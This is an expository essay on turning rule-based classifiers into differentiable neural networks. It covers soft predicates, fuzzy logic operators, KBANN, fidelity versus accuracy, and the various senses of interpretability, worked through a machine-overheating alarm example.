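# Relaxing rule-based classifiers into neural networks: what happens to interpretability, and what rule extraction recovers

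## Rules, thresholds and neural units

A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as tumours into benign and malignant. A rule-based classifier uses if-then statements that a person can write and read. A neural network uses layers of arithmetic with numerical settings learned from labelled examples, and most of those settings have no obvious meaning.

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method for extracting rules from a neural network to 1988. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a three-step process of inserting existing knowledge into a network, refining the network, and extracting the refined knowledge. An expert's rules are often roughly right and training can correct them, but the corrected version may no longer read like rules.

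### From threshold tests to trees

A threshold test compares one measured quantity with a fixed number and comes out true or false. An if-then rule joins one or more such tests to a conclusion. CORELS's *Rule Lists*, a page from a project that learns rules from data, uses the word antecedent for the if-part; many papers also use it for a single condition inside the if-part. Take an invented alarm for a machine that can overheat:

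*If temperature is above 80 °C and vibration is above 5 mm/s, sound the alarm.*

The word "and" makes the if-part a conjunction, so both tests must hold. The rule doesn't use the machine's oil-pressure sensor, even though a reading below 2 bar would worry a mechanic.

One rule seldom covers every case, so people combine several into a rule set or a rule list. In a rule set, the conclusion follows if any rule holds, regardless of order. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) describes this form as an "or" of "ands". For example, to make the alarm use the third sensor, someone could add a rule for high temperature with low oil pressure. The alarm would then sound on (high temperature and vibration) or (high temperature and low oil pressure). In a rule list, order matters because the first rule that applies determines the conclusion, and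 a default at the end covers any remaining cases.

Decision trees look like another kind of object, a branching sequence of questions, but they hold the same content. A tree for the alarm starts by asking whether the temperature is above 80 °C. If it is not, the alarm stays silent. If it is, the tree asks whether vibration is above 5 mm/s. Each end point, or leaf, has exactly one path leading to it, which is why *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) can treat a leaf as a rule whose conditions are the tests along that path. The alarm tree has three:

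- temperature at most 80: silent
- temperature above 80 and vibration at most 5: silent
- temperature above 80 and vibration above 5: alarm

A path is a conjunction of tests, and the tree is the collection of its paths. According to *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015), any tree can also be written as a rule list, and any rule list is a one-sided tree. As a list, the alarm tree becomes "if temperature is at most 80, silent; else if vibration is at most 5, silent; else alarm." The second rule applies only when temperature is above 80, but this condition is only implied by "else".

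### Units, loss and gradient descent

A neural unit does its arithmetic in two steps. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The unit then passes z through an activation function, which gives the unit's output. If the activation is a hard step, which is 1 when z is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, the unit can perform a threshold test exactly. With a weight of 1 on temperature and a bias of −80, it outputs 1 when the temperature is at least 80 °C. This differs from a test for "above 80" only when the reading is exactly 80. A second unit, with a weight of 1 on vibration and a bias of −5, tests whether vibration is at least 5.

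A third unit can combine the two tests. Suppose it takes both outputs with weights of 1 and has a bias of −1.5. Its sum is −1.5 if neither test holds, −0.5 if one does and 0.5 if both do, so it outputs 1 only when both hold. With a bias of −0.5 it would compute "or" instead. With more inputs, choosing the bias in the same way produces an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true.

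Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the inputs and the final output are called hidden layers. The alarm is therefore already a small neural network, with two hidden units and one output unit. It is readable, but problems arise when someone wants to train it.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on a set of examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight and bias it computes the derivative of the loss, meaning the rate at which the loss would change if that one number moved slightly, and then moves the number a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

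w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute all these derivatives. It applies the chain rule in a single pass backwards from the output.

The smooth activation that matters most for rules is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It equals 0.007 at z = −5, 0.5 at 0 and 0.993 at 5. For example, a sigmoid unit with one input x = 2, weight 0.5 and bias −1 has a sum of 0 and an output of 0.5. If the correct label is 1, the cross-entropy loss, a usual choice for classification, is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. The derivative of that loss is −1 for the weight and −0.5 for the bias, so a training step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight to 0.6 and the bias to −0.95. The output rises to 0.562 and the loss falls to 0.576. The unit learns by repeating such steps a few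 hundred times over many examples.

The same procedure fails on the hard alarm. A machine at 78 °C with vibration of 6 mm/s overheated, but the alarm stayed silent because its threshold of 80 °C was too high. Lowering the threshold to 79.9 °C, or even 79 °C, leaves the alarm silent and the error unchanged. Only when the threshold drops below 78 °C does the alarm sound, and the error then falls to zero at once. A graph of the error against the threshold is therefore flat on both sides of a jump. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Gradient descent multiplies the learning rate by this zero slope, so the threshold stays at 80 °C.

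*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook on taking derivatives through computer programs, describes such derivatives as well defined almost everywhere but "uninformative". It also shows that the problem is confined to the test in a rule. An if-else statement can be written as π·v₁ + (1 − π)·v₀, where π is the true-or-false test and v₁ and v₀ are the values that the two branches return. Derivatives pass through v₁ and v₀ without difficulty. So if the alarm returned a probability of failure, gradient descent could correct the 0.9 that it gives for hot, vibrating machines, but not the 80 °C threshold in the test.

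Hard rules can still be learned. A person can try a hundred values for one threshold and keep the best, but ten thresholds with a hundred values each give 10²⁰ combinations. *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes two other options: heuristics that build a tree or list quickly but may miss the best one, and searches that can take too long on large data sets. Researchers relax rules so that they can use gradient descent, which adjusts thousands of numbers at once.

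Relaxation replaces each hard test, and each "and" or "or", with a smooth function. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) presents software libraries that make such replacements for many operations. Their soft step is a sigmoid of x/τ, where x is the distance past the threshold and τ is a softness setting. As τ shrinks towards zero, the soft step approaches the hard one. A larger τ gives more useful derivatives but approximates the original test less accurately. The straight-through estimator is a compromise that computes the output with the hard step and uses a substitute only for the derivatives. *Globally Optimal Training of Neural Networks with Threshold Activation Functions* (2023) describes it as a widely used heuristic.

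### What "interpretable" can mean

Wang and colleagues write that soft rules improve performance "at the cost of model interpretability". That may be true, but "interpretability" covers several properties, and a classifier can lose one while keeping the others.

One is simulatability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposed that a person who fully understands a model should be able to work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in reasonable time. The hard alarm passes this test easily, since it takes two comparisons and an "and". Not every set of rules does, and Lipton denied that rules are interpretable by nature.

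People can misapply even a short rule list. The CORELS page gives a list of three rules and a default for predicting whether someone likes sports: people over 25 do not, people in the eastern US do not, people who wear glasses do not, and everyone else does. The page correctly says that the list predicts a 50-year-old in the western US who wears glasses will not like sports, but it wrongly adds that the prediction would be the opposite if she were 24. She would still wear glasses, so the prediction would stay the same. One mistake on a web page is little evidence about people in general, but a test of simulatability should count errors of this kind. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did so by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and recording the share of correct answers.

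A model can also have parts with stable meanings, a property Lipton calls decomposability. Each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation, such as a tree node that corresponds to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model can be decomposable without being simulatable. A tree with ten thousand such nodes, for instance, is too big to hold in mind, but each node is still clear. The 2020 survey also tested decomposability, by asking how a formula behaves as one of its variables moves within an interval.

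For rules that go through training, "stable" must also mean stable over time. A unit that stood for "vibration above 5 mm/s" before training should still stand for that afterwards, or at least for a vibration test with a different threshold. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* notes that almost every method of rule extraction assumes that training "does not significantly shift the meaning of units". This assumption allows researchers to carry the old labels over to the new rules, but it can fail.

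Grounding is the question of whether a labelled part of a model tracks the thing in the world that its label names. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* with a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The rule is fixed, and the network learns to recognise the two conditions from camera images, but its training rewards only correct decisions to stop or go. Since either condition leads to "stop", a unit labelled "red light" can come to respond to pedestrians as well. The car still stops and goes correctly, but its explanation for stopping in front of a pedestrian would cite a red light that is not there. If a second rule lets the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is on the street, the mislabelled unit can cause the car to hit someone.

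The alarm's "and" is symmetrical, like the car's "or", so if training rewarded only correct alarms, the unit labelled "hot" could end up responding to vibration and the unit labelled "vibrating" to temperature, without changing any alarm. Grounding can also fail without training. If the temperature probe sits next to a steam pipe, the rule is just as short and its first test still checks whether the probe reads above 80 °C, but a reading above 80 °C no longer means that the machine is hot.

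### Fidelity and accuracy

Once someone has extracted rules from a trained network, there are two standards to hold them to. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, define accuracy as the percentage of test examples that the rules classify correctly, and fidelity as the percentage on which the rules agree with the network. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes the same definitions as formulas. If f_R(x) is the rules' answer on a test case x, f_N(x) the network's answer and h(x) the correct one, then

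fidelity = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x))

accuracy = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ h(x))

Suppose a network has learned from all three of the machine's sensors, and someone offers the alarm rule as a description of it. Here are five made-up cases.

| Case | Temperature (°C) | Vibration (mm/s) | Oil pressure (bar) | Alarm needed? | Network | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 6 | 3.0 | yes | alarm | alarm |
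| 2 | 70 | 3 | 3.0 | no | silent | silent |
| 3 | 84 | 4 | 1.5 | yes | silent | silent |
| 4 | 88 | 7 | 3.0 | no | alarm | alarm |
| 5 | 81 | 5.5 | 3.0 | yes | silent | alarm |

The rule agrees with the network in the first four of the five cases, so its fidelity is 80%. It is right in cases 1, 2 and 5, so its accuracy is 60%. The network is right in cases 1 and 2, so its accuracy is 40%.

Raising the rule's temperature threshold from 80 to 82 °C stops it from firing on case 5. Fidelity is then perfect, but accuracy drops to 40%, the same as the network's, because the rules now copy all of the network's answers, including its mistakes. Keeping the threshold at 80 °C and adding the rule for hot machines with oil pressure below 2 bar instead corrects case 3, which raises accuracy to 80% and lowers fidelity to 60%. Zhou similarly argues that where the network is wrong, rules cannot both match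 it and be correct.

An extracted tree's fidelity can be higher or lower than its accuracy. Craven and Shavlik's trees reached 94.1% fidelity and 81.8% accuracy on a heart-disease data set, but 85.7% fidelity and 87.6% accuracy on a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. Neither measure captures any of the three kinds of interpretability, since a list of ten thousand rules could score 100% on both.

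Interpretability needs its own tests at three stages: when the classifier consists of hard rules, after those rules are relaxed but before any training, and after fine-tuning, which adjusts the relaxed rules by gradient descent. At each stage, researchers can test simulatability by asking people to work out the model's answers by hand and counting the errors. They can test stable meaning by identifying what each part responds to and checking whether that description still holds after training. They can test grounding by comparing each labelled part with an independent measurement of the thing it names. The aim is to find out which of these properties relaxation destroys, which fine-tuning destroys, and which researchers can recover by returning to hard rules or extracting new ones.

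## What makes a set of rules readable in the first place

The alarm rule has two separate merits. It is easy to follow because its structure is short and simple, and its words seem to refer to real things because an engineer named its inputs. A reader can lose different things through relaxation and training, depending on whether they relied on the structure or the names.

### Labels

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argued that people give rule-like models too much credit for being interpretable. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The diagram looks transparent because it matches common sense, but the model's mathematics doesn't use the words. A programmer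 could rename the parts so that the model described how room temperature and exercise affect sleep, or replace the words with random strings, and the model would behave the same way.

The alarm rule then becomes:

*If qv7 is above 80 and mz2 is above 5, set k4 to 1.*

Given readings of 85 and 6, anyone can still work out that k4 is 1, but nobody could tell that the rule concerns a machine. The same two comparisons could pick out patients with a diastolic blood pressure above 80 mmHg and a blood sugar above 5 mmol/L. To recover the meaning, someone would have to heat the machine, shake it, and watch which input responds. Researchers use much the same method to find out what a unit in a neural network responds to. Wentworth concludes that rule systems have no advantage here, since a node named "tree" is no easier to verify as a tree detector than an unnamed neuron. He suggests that the success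 of neural networks may be lucky, because their unnamed units don't tempt people into thinking they know what the units mean.

This conclusion depends on what Wentworth means by interpretability. He means grounding, which is connecting a model's internal symbols to things outside it, and he calls this "exactly what interpretability is all about". But the renamed alarm is still as simulatable as the original.

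Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, accepted the argument but thought the title of Wentworth's post went too far. He compared models by how many unlabelled parameters they need for the same problem. A model that needs 5 is obviously more interpretable than a neural network that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model is interpretable. He wrote that a better title would have said that logic and probability systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". The renamed alarm has two inputs, and a mechanic with a heat gun could identify both in a few minutes. With 5,000 parts, the same work takes thousands of experiments, and many of the parts may correspond to nothing with a name.

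A researcher in program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs) raised a different objection in the discussion, that a decision tree imitating a more complicated learned model should be easier to interpret than the model itself. Another participant doubted that this would hold at scale. Anyone could trace a single decision through a tree that imitated the language model GPT-3, they said, but would still have to run the tree to predict what it would do in a new situation. The researcher answered that being able to trace a decision was already an improvement on neural networks.

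Both are right, because tracing one decision and understanding the whole tree are different tasks. A balanced tree with a million leaves has paths of only about 20 tests, so a person can check any one decision in a minute or two, but reading all the paths would take years. The program-synthesis researcher was defending the simulatability of individual decisions, and Wentworth's argument about labels doesn't apply to that.

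An engineer who had trained a small network to approximate a physical system gave a third reply, which does concern grounding. Labels in classical systems usually come from simple sources, such as a calendar for "season" or a valve sensor for "sprinkler". The alarm's first input is called "temperature" because someone wired it to a temperature probe, and training doesn't change what the probe measures. A steam pipe next to the probe can still distort its readings, but one comparison with a second thermometer would reveal the problem.

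The engineer also described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. Anyone who reads it can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Nobody disputes how the detector behaves, but the two definitions classify it differently. The engineer considers it interpretable because its errors are foreseeable, while it is uninterpretable under Wentworth's definition because the part named "tree" does not track trees.

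The engineer's reply seems convincing for the alarm's inputs, but it is much weaker for conclusions that the model computes along the way. Suppose the rules first conclude "worn bearing" from vibration and oil pressure, and a later rule uses that conclusion. No sensor measures wear, so the name's accuracy depends on the judgement of the engineer who chose it. Once training adjusts the thresholds, nothing in the arithmetic ties the conclusion to its name, and its meaning can drift, just as the car's "red light" unit came to respond to pedestrians. Wentworth's argument therefore matters most for intermediate conclusions, which become hidden units when someone turns the rules into a network.

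### Size and layout

Lipton's test of simulatability lets a person consult the model while working through it. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* proposes a harder test, in which the person studies the model for a few hours and must then run it by hand with only a pen and blank paper. The alarm passes this test, and so does Monte Carlo tree search, a method that chooses moves in a game by sampling many possible continuations, because its procedure is short even though running it by hand would take a very long time. A large neural network fails because nobody can memorise its weights. A critic commented that a large decision tree also fails, since nobody can remember all its questions, and the post's author agreed that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones. The test favours models with short descriptions, whether or not those descriptions consist of rules.

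Experiments with people give some idea of where the difficulty begins. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to run models by hand. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions (each a single sigmoid unit) and very small neural networks with three units per hidden layer. Participants worked out a model's answer for one input, then said what the answer would be if one of the numbers changed slightly, without blanks for redoing the sums. The researchers used invented data on which all the models could be perfectly accurate. The inputs were named only by letters, such as a = −80 and b = 200, so the models were like Wentworth's with the labels removed. People could still simulate the smaller ones.

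Slack and colleagues measured the size of the task by counting the operations a computer performs to reach the answer. In a tree, each test counts as three operations and the leaf as two, so a path with five tests takes 17 and a path with ten takes 32. The alarm tree takes 5 operations for a cool machine and 8 for a hot one. As the number of operations rose, people took longer and made more mistakes. They did better with trees and logistic regressions than with neural networks, and they failed on the largest network, although it too was tiny.

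Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) ran a smaller comparison in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave each of fifteen people a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network for keeping a pole balanced on a moving cart. Participants predicted which way each model would push the cart in five situations. They rated the tree and the list as more interpretable and usable than the network, and finished faster with both (p < 0.0001 for each difference).

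Fifteen participants is a small sample, and the published results cover ratings and times but not errors. But the comparison favored the network, because Silva and colleagues had removed its activation functions and reduced its weights to binary values so that participants wouldn't lose patience. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

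Rules also differ among themselves. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, recruited 900 people online for six experiments on rule sets about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens. More than half failed the practice questions, and 367 remained in the analysis. The researchers varied three things:

- the length of the rule set, from 2 to 10 lines
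- the number of new intermediate concepts, from 1 to 5
- how often the conditions that mattered for a case appeared in the rules, from 2 to 5 times

Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new concept added about six. Repetition had little effect on time. None of the three significantly affected accuracy, probably because the instructions prioritized accuracy over speed. People could evidently handle ten lines if they took their time, but the experiments can't show whether they could handle a hundred.

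People were faster with rules that spelled out intermediate concepts than with rules that named them and defined them separately, by about 13 seconds in the medical experiment and 8 in the food experiment. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, since naming concepts makes the lines shorter. For the alarm, an engineer could define "strained" as "vibration above 5 or oil pressure below 2" and then write "if hot and strained, sound the alarm", or put the whole definition inside the rule. With the named version, the reader has to look up the definition. Naming a concept may still help when it is familiar or many rules share it, but the researchers left that question for later studies. The finding is discouraging for a network made from rules, since every hidden unit is a new concept for the reader to look up.

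Layout also affects readability. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules, whose conditions test weighted combinations of inputs. People who used tables were more accurate, faster and more confident, and said they preferred tables. A decision table lists each combination of test results with its answer. The alarm has two tests, hot or not and vibrating or not, so its table needs four entries. But ten yes-or-no tests can need 1,024 entries, so the most readable layout for a small model may be the first to become unusable as the model grows.

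A good display can raise the limit somewhat. In *RuleMatrix* (2018), nine people aged 22 to 30 used an interactive chart with filtering and highlighting to answer questions about a list of 20 rules, each with one to three conditions. They were right most of the time and took just under 15 minutes for 12 tasks. Tasks that required comparing several rules and several inputs took longer.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports no strong preference for simple rules in about 3,000 judgments from an online crowd, and a weak preference for longer rules in some domains. One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to rate a detailed description as more probable than a more general one that covers it. Adding "and the bearings are old" to the alarm rule cannot make it apply to more machines, but may make it sound more convincing. Plausibility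 ratings are therefore a poor measure of which rules people can use.

### Questions a computer can answer about a model

When a model is too big to read, a person can still ask a computer questions about it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used the difficulty of such questions as a formal measure of interpretability. Take the alarm with three yes-or-no inputs: hot, vibrating, and low oil pressure. It sounds when the first two are true. For a machine that is hot and vibrating with normal pressure, someone might ask:

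- What is the smallest change that would silence the alarm? One input, either hot or vibrating.
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the alarm, whatever the other inputs are? "Hot" and "vibrating" together. The technical name for such a set is a sufficient reason.
- If we know only that the machine is hot, how many of the possible cases set off the alarm? Two of the four.

A question about a model with three binary inputs is easy to answer by trying all eight combinations. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and whether a shortcut exists depends on the model's structure. Barceló and colleagues proved results on this for decision trees, perceptrons (single units with a hard step) and multilayer networks. They also consider whether a given set of facts is a sufficient reason for the model's output.

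| Question | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the answer | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many cases get a "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can answer the other questions in polynomial time for every model. A computer can still quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, or a counterexample showing that the answer to a coNP-complete problem is "no". #P-complete problems involve counting solutions. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones, because even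 checking a proposed solution can be coNP-complete.

The structure of a decision tree or a perceptron makes it easy for a computer to find the fewest inputs that must change to reverse an answer. In a tree, the computer can start at the leaves and record, at each test, how many changes are needed to reach a leaf with the opposite answer. For a machine that is neither hot nor vibrating, the vibration test gets the number 1 and the temperature test above it gets 2, so two changes would set off the alarm. In a perceptron, each input adds a fixed amount to the sum, so the computer can rank the inputs by how much they support the current answer and flip the strongest first until the answer changes. Neither method works in a multilayer network, because the effect of one input depends on the values of the others.

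Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another for a given question if answering it for the first class falls into a strictly easier complexity class. By this standard, trees are more interpretable than multilayer networks on every question in the table, and perceptrons are on all but the last. Neither trees nor perceptrons are more interpretable than the other overall. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) adds the question of how much of an input could change without changing the answer, which is also easier for trees and perceptrons than for multilayer networks. Barceló and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest change that alters the answer is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, given limits on the size of the weights and an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP.

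These results describe the worst case in each class, so a particular network may be easy. They also don't address grounding, since the proofs treat every input as a nameless 0 or 1. Barceló and colleagues don't present their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability.

Rule sets are harder to explain than decision trees. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, a study of models that combine the votes of several simpler ones, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) confirmed as part of their proofs that finding a smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for an "or" of "ands", which is the form of a rule set. On this question, rule sets are therefore as hard as multilayer networks. The difficulty comes from the way rules combine. Suppose one rule sounds the alarm for hot machines that vibrate and another for hot machines that do not. Heat alone is then enough to sound the alarm,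 but a reader has to combine the two rules to find this out. This is trivial with two rules, but with hundreds there are far too many combinations to try. A tree avoids the problem because each case follows exactly one path, though a tree equivalent to a rule set can be far larger.

The same paper shows that readable models quickly become hard to interpret when they are combined. Two linear models that vote together are already hard to explain, although each is simple alone. A few trees are still manageable together, but many are not, even if each tree is tiny. Shortening the individual rules or trees therefore doesn't make a model readable if it has too many of them.

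All these questions concern one decision at a time. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, asked which inputs matter to a model overall. They define a global sufficient reason as a set of inputs whose values determine the answer in every case. For the alarm, this set is "hot" and "vibrating", since oil pressure never makes a difference. Finding the smallest such set takes polynomial time for trees, while finding the smallest reason for a single decision is NP-complete. The global problem is also easier than the local one for multilayer networks, though both are harder than they are for trees.

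This is because a single decision can have many minimal reasons. When a machine is neither hot nor vibrating, either fact alone is enough to keep the alarm silent, and the number of such reasons can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Globally, there is only one minimal set of inputs that determines the answer in every case. A computer can find it by going through the inputs in any order and dropping each one that the rest can do without. For perceptrons, the global question is the harder one. Each input's contribution to a single decision is known, but an input with a small weight may matter only when the others bring the sum close to the threshold, and it is hard to find out whether they ever do.

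An explanation that must hold in every possible case has to include an input that matters only once in a million cases. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) therefore considers reasons that fix the answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For a single decision by a tree, even finding a set of inputs from which nothing can be dropped is NP-hard. The same task takes polynomial time for the model as a whole, including for neural networks if the probabilities come from a fixed set of data. A computer can therefore work out efficiently which sensors a trained network mostly relies on, but the result is only a list, such as "temperature, vibration". To get back a rule like the alarm's, someone would still have to recover the thresholds and the "and" that joins the conditions.

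## Turning rules into differentiable units

Relaxing the alarm means replacing the temperature test, the vibration test and the "and" that joins them. Before training, the relaxed alarm still uses the engineer's thresholds, so any difference between its output and the original alarm's comes from the replacements.

### From thresholds to soft predicates

A soft predicate replaces a threshold test with a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The usual choice is a sigmoid:

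degree of truth = σ((x − t) / w)

Here x is the input, t is the threshold and w is the width, which sets how gradually the answer changes. With a threshold of 80 °C and a width of 4 °C, "hot" is 0.5 true at 80 °C, 0.73 at 84 °C, 0.95 at 92 °C and 0.99 at 100 °C. A test for "below" uses t − x instead of x − t.

This gives gradient descent a slope to follow. For the machine that overheated at 78 °C, the soft predicate "hot" has a degree of truth of 0.38, and lowering the threshold to 79 °C raises it to 0.44. This works only if the width is large enough. With a width of 0.1 °C, the same change raises the degree of truth from about two billionths to 0.00005, which is still almost zero.

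A wide sigmoid therefore helps training but blurs the threshold. So Yue and Jha (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression*, start with wide sigmoids, sharpen them during training, and switch to hard steps for the final predictions. They take the initial thresholds from decision trees.

### Four versions of "and"

Fuzzy logics, which allow degrees of truth, offer several replacements for "and" and "or". Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, compare many of them, including the first three in this table. The fourth is an ordinary sigmoid unit with weights chosen to imitate a rule. Let a be the degree of truth of "hot" and b that of "vibrating", which has a width of 1 mm/s. The last column gives the alarm's score for a machine at 82 °C and 5.4 mm/s, where a is 0.62 and b is 0.60.

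| Version | a and b | a or b | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.37 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 0.22 |
| Minimum and maximum | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.60 |
| KBANN unit | σ(4a + 4b − 6) | σ(4a + 4b − 2) | 0.25 |

In the three fuzzy versions, "not a" is 1 − a. The product is the probability that two independent events both happen. The Łukasiewicz version adds up how far each condition falls short of 1, here 0.38 and 0.40, and subtracts the total from 1. The minimum depends only on the weakest condition.

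The hard rule sounds the alarm for this machine, since 82 °C is above 80 and 5.4 mm/s is above 5. If the relaxed rule sounds the alarm whenever its score is above 0.5, only the version that uses the minimum gives the same result. The other three change the decision before any training. At 100 °C and 10 mm/s, both soft predicates are 0.99 and all four versions sound the alarm, with scores between 0.87 and 0.99.

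### How KBANN builds a network from rules

Towell and Shavlik's *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994) describes KBANN, which turns an expert's rules into a network that gradient descent can refine. Known facts become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units and final conclusions become output units. Each condition in a rule becomes a link with a weight of 4, or −4 if the condition is negated. Towell and Shavlik chose 4 because it worked well in practice.

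KBANN uses sigmoid units that subtract their bias instead of adding it. For a conjunction with P positive conditions, the bias is (P − ½) × 4. If all P conditions hold and no negated condition does, the weighted sum is 4P, which is 2 more than the bias, so the unit outputs σ(2), or 0.88. If one positive condition fails or one negated condition holds, the sum is 2 less than the bias and the output is 0.12. The alarm has two conditions, so its bias is 6.

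For a disjunction the bias is always 2, which one true condition can overcome. KBANN also accepts M-of-N rules and sets their bias as it does for a conjunction, with M in place of P. A rule that needs two of four conditions therefore gets a bias of 6.

Combining several rules for the same conclusion in one unit can produce errors. Suppose an alarm should sound for machines that are hot and vibrating, or hot with low oil pressure. If one unit takes all three conditions with weights of 4 and a bias of 6, any two of them will activate it. The alarm would then sound for a cool machine that vibrates and has low oil pressure, which neither rule covers.

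A larger weight on "hot" would solve this case, but reweighting doesn't work in general. Towell and Shavlik give an example in which one rule needs conditions 1, 2 and 3, and another needs 4, 5, 6 and 7. For a single unit to respond to either set, the weights in each set must add up to more than the bias, so all seven must add up to more than twice the bias. But the same seven conditions can also be split into 1, 3, 4 and 7 in one group and 2, 5 and 6 in the other. The weights in at least one of these groups must then exceed the bias too, although neither group satisfies a rule. KBANN avoids this by giving each rule its own hidden unit and joining these units with an "or".

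The complete translation has seven steps:

1. Rewrite the rules so that each alternative with several conditions has its own intermediate conclusion.
2. Build the units and links, with the weights and biases above.
3. Number each unit by its level, which is the length of the longest path to it from an input.
4. Add extra hidden units, if the user asks for them.
5. Add inputs that the rules don't mention but an expert considers relevant.
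6. Link every unit to every unit on the next level, with a weight of zero where the rules specify no link.
7. Add a tiny random number to every weight and bias.

For the original alarm, steps 5 and 6 add oil pressure and connect it with a weight of zero. The new link has no effect yet, but training can strengthen it. The random numbers are too small to affect the network's answers, but without them, units with identical weights could receive identical updates and never learn different things.

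These added links can greatly outnumber the ones that come from rules. Towell and Shavlik's network for recognising promoters takes 57 positions in a stretch of DNA as input, with four input units for each. Their rules produce 12 units on the first level, so there are 2,736 links between the inputs and that level, of which only 77 correspond to conditions in the rules. Before training, the links that come from rules are easy to pick out because their weights are close to 4 and the rest are close to 0.

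Towell and Shavlik write that the initial network makes the same classifications as the rules. With a weight of 4, this is not always true, because the unit for a true conclusion outputs 0.88 instead of 1. If a unit joins five such conclusions with "and", its weighted sum is 17.6 and its bias is 18, so it outputs 0.41 even though all five are true. An "or" over five rules, each missing one condition, outputs 0.59 when it should be below 0.5. Doubling the weights to 8 fixes both cases. The promoter rules have at most four alternatives for any conclusion, which keeps the output of such an "or" just below 0.5.

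In KBANN, the user divides the temperature range into intervals and each interval becomes an input unit, whereas the relaxed alarm uses a sigmoid around 80 °C. The alarm score of 0.25 combines KBANN's "and" with the soft predicates described earlier.

### Where the gradient goes

The choice of "and" also determines which conditions training can adjust. The next table shows how fast the alarm's score rises as each soft predicate rises, with "hot" listed before "vibrating". At 76 °C and 4.5 mm/s, both readings are below their thresholds, and the degree of truth is 0.27 for "hot" and 0.38 for "vibrating".

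| Version | 82 °C, 5.4 mm/s | 76 °C, 4.5 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.60, 0.62 | 0.38, 0.27 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Minimum | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| KBANN unit | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.12, 0.12 |

If the cooler machine overheated, the Łukasiewicz version could learn nothing from it, because its gradient is zero whenever the degrees of truth of the n conditions add up to less than n − 1. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that the gradient is non-zero on only 1/n! of all possible inputs, which is half of them for two conditions and one in 3,628,800 for ten. The share in a real data set could be much higher or lower, because the values of soft predicates aren't spread evenly. The Łukasiewicz "or" also has a zero gradient once the degrees of truth add up to more than 1.

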